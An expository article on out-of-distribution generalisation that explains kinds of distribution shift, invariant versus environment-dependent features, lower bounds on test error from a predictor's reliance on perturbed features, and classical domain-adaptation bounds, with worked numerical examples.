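# Out-of-distribution generalisation: how the features a predictor relies on limit its accuracy in new environments

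## Environments, risk and the kinds of distribution shift

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a predictor's ability to stay accurate under conditions that differ from those of its training. A predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a guess at some target, such as the animal in the photograph or the patient's diagnosis. A training algorithm chooses the function by fitting it to examples that come with the right answer. The standard theory of learning covers the case where later inputs come from the same source as those examples. But the source can change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a photographer travels somewhere new, and a feature that was correlated with the target during training may stop being so. A predictor whose output depends on that feature must then make errors, and a short proof gives a lower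 bound on these errors based on how strongly the output depends on the feature.

The usual illustration is a classifier for cows and camels, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, present as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can get nearly all of its training pictures right by sorting green from beige. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. (The training method in the paper's title was an attempt to keep features like the background out of the predictor.)

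The camel example is hypothetical, but some evidence supports the cow example. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image labeller three pictures of cows. It labelled the cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the two pictures taken at the seaside, its five most confident labels included "beach" but not "cow".

### Risk in one environment and across many

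An environment is one set of conditions for collecting data: a hospital, a camera site, a country, a year. Each environment e has its own joint distribution Pᵉ(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input X and target Y. A loss function ℓ scores each guess against the truth, and the risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from Pᵉ.

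If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate.

Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because only a sample from the distribution is available. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training, instead picks the function with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. This is justified on the assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Practitioners often arrange their data to make this assumption true. For example, the MNIST handwritten digits come from an older collection whose writers worked under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled the data so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling removes the information about how the data change between sources, which would show which patterns are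 stable.

A predictor that must work in unsampled environments should be judged by its worst-case risk, the largest value of Rᵉ(f) over a stated set of seen and unseen environments. ERM and worst-case risk can rank predictors in opposite orders. Suppose that cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, and that camels stand in deserts at the same rates. A classifier that uses only the background errs on 20% of the pictures from the first country and 10% from the second, or 15% of the pool if the two sets are equal in size. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape errs on 20% everywhere because some pictures are blurred. ERM therefore selects the background classifier, which has the lower pooled error. In a third country, where only 10% of cows stand on pasture and only 10% of camels stand in deserts, the background classifier errs on 90%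 of the pictures. Its worst-case risk over the three countries is therefore 90%, compared with 20% for the shape classifier.

This definition depends heavily on which environments the stated set includes. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) warns that if the set is too large, it includes environments with arbitrary labels, and no predictor can do well. If it is too narrow, it may leave out the change that matters once the predictor is in use. Someone has to decide which hospitals, periods or user groups are plausible, and that choice cannot be derived from a theorem.

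### Covariate shift, label shift and a changed relation

A joint distribution factors as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), where the bar means "given". The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while P(Y|X) does not. For example, a model that estimates the risk of a hip fracture from age might be fitted in a town of young families and then used in a town of pensioners. A 75-year-old has the same risk in both towns, but the second town has many more 75-year-olds. A model that is right at every age remains right in the second town, but a straight line that fits well only between ages 20 and 50 will give poor estimates for many more people there.

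Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while P(X|Y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data gathered up to August, in which 0.1% of cases are positive. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The disease has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

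Label shift generally alters P(Y|X) as well. If 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else cough, a person with a cough has about a 0.9% probability of pneumonia when 0.1% of people have the disease, and about a 32% probability when 5% have it. The rate of coughing in each group hasn't changed, but a classifier that learned the first probability now gives an estimate that is far too low. The exception, which *Dive into Deep Learning* notes, is a target that the input fully determines. P(Y|X) is then always 0 or 1, so a change in label frequencies cannot alter it, and covariate shift and label shift can occur at the same time.

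The relation between inputs and target can also change in its own right, which many authors call concept shift. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts a study by Zech and colleagues (2018) of pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to find a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so the network could use its position as a clue to how common pneumonia was at the hospital the image came from. At a fourth hospital, the same position could go with any rate of pneumonia.

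The kind of shift a predictor faces depends on the features it uses. A clear photograph is enough to tell whether the animal is a cow, so a move from pastures to beaches is only a covariate shift for a classifier that uses the whole picture well. For a classifier that uses only the background, the relation between background and label has changed, because the probability of a cow given sand is different after the move.

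Field data tend to mix several kinds of distribution shift. Beery and colleagues trained a network on images from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from those sites and from nine new ones in the same region. It misclassified 19.06% of images from the familiar sites and 41.04% from the new ones. When they cropped the images to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The background therefore contributed to the errors, but the ratio of the new-site error rate to the familiar-site rate rose from about 2.2 to 2.4. The sites also differed in their mix of species, and the cameras in type and viewpoint. The network is now old and the figures are of historical interest, but it is still difficult to attribute the loss of accuracy to one cause.

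### With and without data from the new environment

How a learner can deal with a shift depends heavily on the data it has. In domain adaptation ("domain" is another word for environment), the learner has labelled data from the training environments and some data, usually unlabelled, from the test environment. In domain generalisation, it has labelled data from several training environments and no data from the test environment.

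The January clinic is a case of adaptation. If the assumption about the shift is right, its unlabelled data can be used to estimate q, the new share of patients with pneumonia. Suppose that on held-out training data the classifier flags 60% of true pneumonia cases and 0.04% of healthy patients. Under label shift these two rates stay the same in January, so the classifier should flag a share of 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q) of all patients. Setting this equal to the observed 5% gives q of about 8.3%. This is the method of Lipton and colleagues for two classes, with invented rates. With more classes, the method solves a system of linear equations, and it works even for a biased classifier as long as the system has a unique solution.

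In domain generalisation, the learner has no data from the test environment from which to infer the shift. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) concludes that the learner must therefore assume that something holds across both training and test environments, and that methods differ in what they assume. It also describes this harder problem as the closest approximation to real prediction, where nobody knows beforehand how the data will differ.

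### Structural equations and interventions

One way to state such an assumption is to describe how the data come about. A structural equation model is a list of equations, one per variable, that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. The variables on the right-hand side of an equation are the direct causes of the one on the left. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three:

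- X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. Here X₁ is the direct cause of the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, which creates a new environment. For instance, one can hold X₂ at zero or change σ². If any intervention were allowed, including an arbitrary new equation for Y, prediction would be impossible. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore allow only interventions that leave the expected value of Y given its direct causes unchanged, keep the noise in Y within a finite range, and do not make any variable one of its own causes.

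Suppose the training data come from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20, and we predict Y by least squares. Regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regression on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The regression gives little weight to the cause, X₁, because X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance 10 or 20, while X₂ differs from Y by noise of variance only 1. In the first environment, the mean squared error is 0.91 with both variables and 10 with X₁ alone, so ERM selects the regression on both.

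Now suppose an intervention sets X₂ to one million. The regression on both variables is then off by roughly 900,000, and its error grows without bound as X₂ increases. The rule "predict X₁" has the same error as before. It is the only linear rule whose worst-case risk over all the permitted interventions is finite.

### Invariant and environment-dependent features

A feature is invariant if its relation to the target is the same in every environment considered, and environment-dependent if that relation changes between environments. In the three-variable model, X₁ is invariant and X₂ is environment-dependent.

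X₂ fits the name even when its equation doesn't change. When σ² rises from 10 to 20, the rule X₂ ← Y + noise stays the same, but the best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ alone rises from 0.952 to 0.976 because Y varies more. As in the cough example, the mechanism that produces the feature from the target can stay constant while the best prediction of the target from the feature changes.

Much of the literature calls environment-dependent features "spurious". In statistics, as Bell and Wang explain, a correlation between two variables is spurious when neither causes the other and it is due to chance or to a third variable that affects both. By that definition X₂ is not spurious, since Y causes it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word for this reason. In their model the label causes two groups of features, which differ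 only in whether their dependence on the label is the same in every environment or varies.

The word "spurious" can also wrongly suggest that a correlation is unreliable. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither acts on the other, so their correlation is spurious in the textbook sense. Bell and Wang point out that it is still dependable enough to predict one from the other. They surveyed machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found very few that used a causal definition. Most used practical criteria, such as whether the correlation carried over to new data or whether a human would have used it.

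Correlations in a single dataset are not enough to identify which features are dangerous to rely on. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) describes a toy grammar in which a feature correlates with the label even though changing the feature would not change the label. It also describes a case in which changing the feature does change the label, but the two are uncorrelated. Eisenstein concludes that distinguishing harmful correlations from harmless ones requires domain knowledge.

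### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, but they disagree on other inputs. Zhao gives a short proof that, without further assumptions, no learner can therefore guarantee low error in the test environment. Let A be a set of inputs that never occur in training but occur in the test environment with probability Q(A). Two worlds can have the same training data and the same labels outside A, but opposite labels on every input in A. The learner gets the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same predictor, which is right on each input in A in one world and wrong in the other. The probability of meeting an input in A and mislabelling it therefore sums to Q(A) across the two worlds, so in at least one of them the predictor errs with probability Q(A)/2 or more. Neither more training data of the same sort nor a better algorithm would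 help.

A predictor can fail in a new environment even when training and test inputs overlap, because the relation between input and target may change on inputs the learner has already seen. Something has to stay fixed across environments, and the learner has to be told what it is or guess. Several training environments can help it guess, but only if they differ in the relevant respect. For example, if cows stand on pasture in exactly 90% of the pictures from every country in the training set, nobody could tell from the data that the background is less stable than the animal's shape.

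## How reliance on a perturbed feature sets a lower bound on test error

A lower bound on a predictor's error in a new environment also limits its accuracy. For example, a classifier that must err on at least 35% of inputs can be right on at most 65%. The argument for the bound starts with a change in a feature that alters the predictor's output but not the target. The output cannot be right both before and after such a change.

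The error caused by relying on a perturbed feature depends on the loss function and on how the feature behaves in the new environment. Let C be the invariant feature, S the environment-dependent feature that the test environment perturbs, and f(C, S) the output of a predictor that stays fixed after training. C and S can each represent a group of features.

### Squared loss

Suppose that in the test environment S carries no information about the target Y beyond what C carries, so that E[Y | C, S] = E[Y | C]. This would hold for the cow pictures if someone pasted every animal onto a randomly chosen background. Write m(C) for E[Y | C], the best prediction from C alone. Write g(C) for E[f(C, S) | C], the predictor's output averaged over the values that S takes when C is fixed. The error then splits into three parts:

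Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − g) + (g − f).

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross terms, and every cross term has an expected value of zero. Once C is fixed, m − g is a constant, while Y − m and g − f both average to zero. That removes the two products containing m − g. The product of Y − m and g − f vanishes because Y − m still averages to zero when S is fixed as well, and only this step uses the assumption about S. The result is

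risk = E[Var(Y | C)] + E[(m(C) − g(C))²] + E[Var(f | C)].

The first term, the noise, is the error that no predictor can remove in this environment. The second, the offset, is the error of the averaged prediction g. The third, the reliance, is the variance of the output when C is fixed, so it comes entirely from S. None of the terms can be negative, so the risk is at least the noise plus the reliance. For example, if f is a linear rule that gives S a weight of 0.5, and S has a variance of 4 at every value of C, the reliance is 0.5² × 4 = 1. The risk is then at least 1 above the noise, however well the rule uses C.

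Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, prove this identity with the noise and the offset combined. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove a closely related result for tasks with a symmetry, such as classifying images whose labels stay the same under rotation. They split a predictor into a part that respects the symmetry and a part that does not, and show that the size of the second part determines the extra risk. Averaging the output over all rotations at test time therefore helps, whatever function the training produced.

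For other losses that are convex in the prediction, such as the logistic loss, the result still gives the direction of the change in risk, but not its exact size. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) uses Jensen's inequality, by which the loss of an average output is at most the average of the losses. Averaging f over irrelevant changes to the input therefore never raises its average risk over those changes.

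The reliance term is zero if S takes a single value throughout the test environment. For example, if every test picture has the same beige backdrop, the classifier's output does not vary with the background, but the backdrop still pushes every output towards "camel". All the harm is then in the offset. A reliance term of zero in one test environment therefore does not prove that the predictor ignores S.

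Statisticians have long measured similar quantities. In work on computer simulations, the "total index" of an input is the expected variance that remains after fixing all the other inputs, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) traces it to Homma and Saltelli in 1996. Applied to the output of f, this index is the reliance term. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead defines "model reliance" as the expected loss after swapping a feature's values between observations, divided by the original loss. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles, and values below 1 are possible. This ratio depends on the data as well as the predictor. If S is unrelated to both Y and C, swapping its values leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the ratio is 1 even for a predictor whose output varies widely with S.

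### A linear regression with unbounded worst-case risk

The three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows how large the offset can become. Let X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10, and let the noise in X₂ have variance 1.

The least-squares weights follow from a short argument. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals the noise in Y plus the noise in X₂. Of its total variance of 11, the noise in Y contributes 10, so the best linear estimate of that noise is (10/11)(X₂ − X₁). Adding this estimate to X₁ gives the prediction

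f = X₁ + (10/11)(X₂ − X₁) = (1/11)X₁ + (10/11)X₂.

To see why its training risk is only 0.91, against 10 for the rule "predict X₁", write N for the noise in Y, β for the true coefficients (here 1 and 0) and b for the predictor's coefficients. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) expands the risk of any linear predictor as

risk = E[N²] + E[((β − b)ᵀX)²] + 2E[N(β − b)ᵀX].

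In the training environment the three terms are 10, 9.09 and −18.18, which sum to 0.91. The last term is negative because X₂ contains N, so the regression can recover most of the noise in Y from X₂.

Now suppose an intervention fixes X₂ at a number k. X₂ no longer contains N, and the last term becomes zero. The middle term becomes (100/121)(10 + k²), so the risk is

10 + (100/121)(10 + k²) ≈ 18.26 + 0.826k².

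Even at k = 0, the regression's risk is well above 10, because the regression gives X₁ only one eleventh of the weight it should have. When |k| exceeds about 1.45, the regression does worse than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 20. At k = 10, the regression's risk is 100.9, while the rule "predict X₁" still has a risk of 10.

X₂ is constant here, so the reliance term is zero and all of the risk above 10 comes from the offset. If X₂ instead varied independently of X₁ and Y, with mean k and variance v, the reliance term would add 0.826v to the risk.

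For general weights w₁ and w₂, the risk with X₂ fixed at k is 10 + 10(1 − w₁)² + w₂²k². If w₂ is not zero, the risk grows without limit as k grows, so the worst-case risk is infinite unless w₂ = 0. In practice, the effect depends on the values X₂ can take. With w₂ = 0.01, an X₂ of one million adds 100 million to the risk, but an X₂ of 10 adds only 0.01. If X₂ comes from a sensor with a limited range, a small weight on it may be harmless.

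### Classification and the two-bit model

For classification, take an input x from the training environment and change S in a way that leaves the label alone. Call the changed input x′, and suppose that the test environment consists of these changed inputs. Let r be the probability that the two predictions f(x) and f(x′) differ. The two inputs share a label, so when the predictions differ, at least one of them is wrong. The share of such pairs therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates:

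r ≤ training error + test error, and so test error ≥ r − training error.

"Training error" here means the error rate in the training environment as a whole, including on fresh examples from it. If a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary pictures and changes its answer on 40% of them when someone swaps the background, it errs on at least 35% of the altered pictures. With only two classes there is also an exact formula:

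test error = r − training error + 2 × (probability that both predictions are wrong).

The bound is tight when the classifier never gets both members of a pair wrong.

The ingredients of this elementary argument appear in published work. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) defines pairs of inputs that differ only by an intervention on one component, and uses them to formalise what it calls "poke it and see what happens" tests, in which a tester alters a supposedly irrelevant part of the input. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output is the same for both members of each pair, which means r = 0. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the same inequality in the opposite direction to guarantee low error for predictors that depend on few features. Its proof bounds a predictor's test error from above by its rate of disagreement with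 a good reference predictor plus the reference's own error.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-bit toy problem that can be worked through by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, X₁, differs from the label with probability α, which is the same in every environment. The second bit, X₂, differs from the label with probability β, which varies between environments. The model is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digit images, with X₁ representing the digit's shape and X₂ its colour. In the first setting, α is 25%, and β is 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other.

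A classifier that follows the second bit, X₂, errs on 10% of inputs in the first environment. Suppose the test environment flips X₂ in every input but leaves the first bit and the label unchanged. Every prediction then changes, so r = 1 and the test error must be at least 1 − 0.1 = 90%. The actual error is exactly 90%, because X₂ now disagrees with the label on 90% of inputs.

ERM chooses such a classifier. In the pooled training data X₂ disagrees with the label 15% of the time. When both bits are +1, the chance of a positive label is proportional to 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 and the chance of a negative one to 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so the best prediction under squared loss is 0.89. When X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, the same calculation gives −0.31. The sign of the prediction always follows X₂. The best rule that uses only X₁ predicts 0.5 or −0.5. Taking half the squared error as the loss, as Kamath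 and colleagues do, the average losses are:

| How often X₂ disagrees with the label | ERM | Rule using X₁ only | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 20% (training) | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.576 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The bottom row gives the losses that Kamath and colleagues report for the flipped environment, where ERM does far worse than a predictor that ignores its input. At 50%, X₂ is pure noise and the squared-loss identity applies exactly. The noise term is 0.75, the offset term is 0.04 and the reliance term is 0.36. They sum to a squared error of 1.15, which is twice the 0.576 in the table because the table reports half the squared error.

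### When the bounds are empty or do not apply

The squared-loss bound can fail if S still carries information about Y in the test environment. In that case one of the cross terms remains, and the identity becomes

risk = noise + offset + reliance − 2E[Cov(Y, f | C)].

The covariance is positive if S moves the output in the same direction as the target. For the ERM predictor in the two-bit model, the sum is 0.75 + 0.00 + 0.30 − 0.72 = 0.33 when X₂ disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and 0.75 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.97 when it disagrees 90% of the time. The reliance is 0.30 in both environments, but the covariance changes sign, so relying on S lowers the error in the first environment and raises it in the second. Using the second bit stops reducing the error at some rate of disagreement between 20% and 50%. The bound holds when the covariance is zero or negative, but can fail when it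 is positive.

The linear example has the same limitation. If the variances of X₁ and the noise in Y both rise from 10 to 20 and the equation for X₂ stays the same, the regression trained at variance 10 has a risk of 0.99, while the rule "predict X₁" has a risk of 20. Using X₂ is therefore the better choice for anyone certain that its equation will never change.

The classification bound needs a perturbation that preserves the label. Replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" in a film review should change a sentiment classifier's answer, and a high r would then be a merit. If the perturbation changes the label with probability q, the same reasoning gives only

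test error ≥ r − q − training error.

The bound is also uninformative when r is smaller than the training error. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of training inputs and changes its answer on 8% of pairs. Its test error could be anywhere from 2%, if every change corrects a mistake, to 18%, if every change introduces one. The rate of changed answers alone therefore does not show whether the perturbation increased the error.

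The bounds are derived by comparing the outputs of one fixed function, so they need not hold for a predictor that adapts to the test environment. In the two-bit model, a learner can adapt using only unlabelled inputs if it knows that α is still 25%. The two bits err independently given the label, so they agree on a fraction 0.75 − 0.5β of inputs, which is 70% when β is 10% and 30% when β is 90%. The learner can measure this agreement, solve for β, and reverse its use of the second bit when β is 90%, which brings its error back to 10%.

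*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) develops this approach. The method summarises each environment from a sample of observations and learns a rule that maps the summary to the set of inputs to use. Its guarantee covers the average risk over environments and assumes that the test environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments. Part of the error term shrinks only as the number of training environments grows, so very large samples from two hospitals would not be enough.

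All these bounds take the perturbation as given. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye et al., 2021) instead starts from how features behave across the training environments. It measures a feature's variation (how unstable it is between environments) and its informativeness (how well it separates the labels). An "expansion function" specifies how much more a feature may vary over all environments than over the training ones. *HYPO* (2024) restates the resulting upper and lower bounds on test error, both of which depend on the variation seen in training. The lower bound covers cases where variation expands beyond its training level. The training data do not determine the expansion function, so choosing it still requires an assumption about the unseen environments.

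### A general theorem that lacks these conditions

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, claims a bound with no such restrictions. He assumes a structural equation model and divides the features into causally invariant ones and environment-specific "spurious" ones. According to the theorem, any predictor that uses a spurious feature has a worst-case risk above R*, the best risk attainable under the causal mechanism, and the gap is proportional to the strength of the spurious correlation in the worst environment.

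Because S is not invariant, P(Y | S) differs from its training value in some environment. According to the proof, a predictor that uses S there relies on a changed relation, "causing excess risk". The excess risk does not follow, because a changed relation can still be useful.

The three-variable model provides a counterexample to the theorem. X₁ and the noise in Y each still have variance 10, but the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. This changes the relation between X₂ and Y, and the best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ alone falls from 0.952 in the first environment to 0.909 in the second. The regression with weights 1/11 and 10/11 relies heavily on X₂ and has a risk of 0.91 in the first environment and 1.74 in the second. The causal rule "predict X₁" has a risk of 10 in both. The theorem implies that the regression's worst-case risk over these two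 environments is above 10, but it is only 1.74.

The theorem would need an environment in which S stops helping, but the stated assumptions do not guarantee one. A minimax theorem for causal predictors avoids this problem because it takes the worst case over every environment that preserves the relation between C and Y. Fokoué also does not define "uses". In the linear example, the harm from fixing X₂ at k is w₂²k², so a weight of 0.9 does far more harm than a weight of 0.0001. A gap that depends only on the strength of the correlation does not account for this difference.

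Fokoué's simulations are more persuasive than the theorem because the feature does become harmful in their test environments. In one simulation, the link between a feature and Z, a hidden cause of the target, reverses sign at test time. The mean squared error of ordinary regression rises to about 18 times its training value, while that of a "causally adjusted" predictor rises to only 1.06 times. The feature remains informative after the reversal, so the simple squared-loss identity doesn't apply, but the negative covariance makes the error even larger. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adjusted predictor receives Z itself.

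Another simulation fits the classification bound well. Colour agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p at test time, which is equivalent to flipping every colour without changing the labels. At p = 0.98, ERM's test accuracy falls to 14%, while a predictor that uses only shape stays near 85% in both environments.

### Measuring reliance with a rubber ruler

With real features, it is usually hard to perturb S and be certain that the target stays the same. Tanaka and colleagues found a task where one can be certain, which is choosing between optimisation algorithms. These algorithms search for the point where a function is lowest. No algorithm is best on every function, so researchers train models to predict from a sample of a function's values which algorithm will do better.

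In the main experiment, the candidates were two algorithms, BIPOP CMA-ES and Adaptive Nelder–Mead, that compare values with one another but never use their size. The target was the probability that CMA-ES beats Nelder–Mead. Stretching the scale of the values unevenly preserves their order, so both algorithms take exactly the same steps and the target cannot change. Tanaka and colleagues reran the algorithms on stretched versions of their 240 test problems and confirmed that the target was identical on every one.

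The training set consisted of 2,400 variants of 24 standard functions in ten dimensions, and the test problems were further variants of the same functions. The researchers stretched the function values of each test problem with a new random smooth increasing curve. For each problem, they rescaled the values at 500 sampled points to run from 0 to 1 and computed 59 features from them. Stretching cannot affect 36 of these features, which depend only on the positions of the points or the order of their values, but it changes the other 23.

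A neural network trained on all 59 features had an R² (the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A network trained only on the 36 invariant features had an R² of 0.45 on both. Random forests and boosted decision trees gave similar results.

The drop also implies that the predictions moved by some minimum amount. Each problem keeps its target, so by the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square change in the predictions is at least as large as the rise in root-mean-square error. That error rose from about 0.39 to 0.88 standard deviations of the target, so the predictions must have moved by roughly 0.49 or more. Only the 23 changeable features could have caused this, so the network relied on them even though all the invariant features were available.

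The figure of 0.23 depends on the random curves, and four more draws gave values between −0.04 and 0.13. The advantage of the invariant features is less certain than the drop. When Tanaka and colleagues resampled the 24 functions as well as the test problems, the 95% interval was −0.10 to 0.62 for the advantage and 0.35 to 1.09 for the drop, so only the interval for the drop excludes zero.

An invariant predictor can achieve an R² above 0.45. The changeable features mix information about the order of the values, which the algorithms use, with information about their size, which they do not use. Tanaka and colleagues note that the squared-loss argument therefore applies only to the part of the information that loses its relation to the target. When they replaced the values with their ranks before computing the features, R² was 0.66 on both the original and stretched problems. When they gave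 the network both sets of features, its R² still fell from 0.85 on the original problems to 0.25 on the stretched ones.

Training on stretched copies of the problems worked better. It raised the R² of the network with both sets of features from 0.26 to 0.69 on kinds of stretching curves that were absent from training, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.76 on the original problems. Training on extra unstretched problems did not produce this gain.

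The same test is much harder to interpret for algorithms that use the size of the values. BOBYQA and Dual Annealing do, so the transformation changed the target as well as the features. A network that used only rank-based features gave the same predictions before and after the transformation, yet its R² fell from 0.63 to −0.95. The drop cannot come from reliance on the changed values, because the network never received them.

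Removing the reliance also did little to improve predictions on new kinds of problems. Tanaka and colleagues held each of the 24 functions out of training in turn and tested on it. R² was below zero for every combination of features and training data, so all the predictors, including those that used only ranks, did worse than always guessing the mean of the test targets.

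## 2000–2019: bounds based on the distance between training and test distributions

An older family of guarantees says that the test error is at most the training error plus a penalty for the distance between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The lower bound from reliance starts instead from a known change to a known feature. Most of the older guarantees belong to domain adaptation and use unlabelled inputs from the test environment (the "target domain") as well as labelled training data (from the "source domain").

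### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, only the frequencies of the inputs change, so one can correct for the shift by counting some training examples more heavily than others. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the inputs in training and at test time, and give each training example the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Then

test risk = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)],

because multiplying by w replaces the training density with the test density and P(Y|X) is the same in both environments. Shimodaira (2000) used such weights to fit statistical models, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls the method the classical solution to domain adaptation.

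In the hip-fracture example, suppose that people over 75 make up 2% of the training town and 20% of the second town. Each person over 75 then gets a weight of 10, and each younger person a weight of about 0.82. These weights help little if the model is flexible enough to be right at every age, but they help a straight line more because they make it fit best at the ages that are common in the second town.

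The formula fails if p(x) is zero where q(x) is not. If nobody in the training town is over 75, there is no one to give the extra weight to, so the weighted average leaves out a fifth of the second town. The model could be wrong about all of those people without any sign of it in the training data.

Having few training examples from a group is also a problem. If 2 of 1,000 training residents are over 75, each gets a weight of 100. The effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is then about 48, so the weighted sample is roughly as informative as 48 people drawn from the second town. The problem is worse with photographs, because two cameras almost never produce the same array of pixels.

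### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Another approach leaves the examples unweighted and adds a penalty for the mismatch. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended a conference paper of 2006 and proved the best-known bound of this kind. It covers classification with two labels. For every classifier h in a fixed class H, such as all linear classifiers,

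test error(h) ≤ training error(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the training inputs and some share of the test inputs. The divergence term ½d(P, Q), where d is the HΔH-divergence, is the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of classifiers in H, so it lies between 0 and 1. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

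The proof uses the classifier h* that achieves λ. In the test environment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most ½d. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding the test error of h*, the two training errors and ½d gives the bound.

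The divergence term can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, provided the class H has limited complexity. Ben-David and colleagues first prove a bound with the ordinary distance between distributions, which is the largest difference in probability over all possible sets of inputs. However, nobody can estimate that distance reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. To estimate the divergence term, one trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. If the best such classifier misclassifies a fraction e of the inputs in two equally large samples, the estimate is 1 − 2e. Finding the best classifier is usually intractable, so in practice people use an approximation.

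The theorem's allowance for sampling error can be large. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 (the class can label some set of 10 points in every possible way, but no set of 11) and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each environment, this allowance adds about 0.2 to the bound at 95% confidence.

In the two-bit model, the first bit disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every environment, while the second bit's rate of disagreement varies between environments. Let H contain every rule based on the available bits, and let h be the rule that predicts the label to be equal to the second bit. On training inputs, h is wrong 10% of the time.

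| Available bits | Second bit's disagreement, training → test | Training error | Divergence term | λ | Bound | Actual test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% → 20% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Both | 10% → 90% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Second only | 10% → 90% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, the two bits disagree on 30% of training inputs and 70% of test inputs, which gives a divergence term of 0.40. The best joint classifier follows the first bit and misclassifies 25% of inputs in each environment, so λ is 0.50.

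In the bottom row, the second bit is +1 half the time in both environments, so the inputs have exactly the same distribution and the divergence term is zero. But the bit's relation to the label has reversed, and this change appears only in λ. Estimating λ requires labels from the test environment, which the learner doesn't have. A small divergence between the input distributions is therefore reassuring only if there is already reason to think that λ is small.

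The bound also doesn't help in choosing between classifiers in the same class. The divergence term and λ depend on H and the two environments, but not on h, so ranking classifiers by the bound is the same as ranking them by training error. In the middle row, the rule that follows the first bit has a test error of only 0.25, but its bound is 1.15, which is worse than the bound of 1.00 for the rule that follows the second bit.

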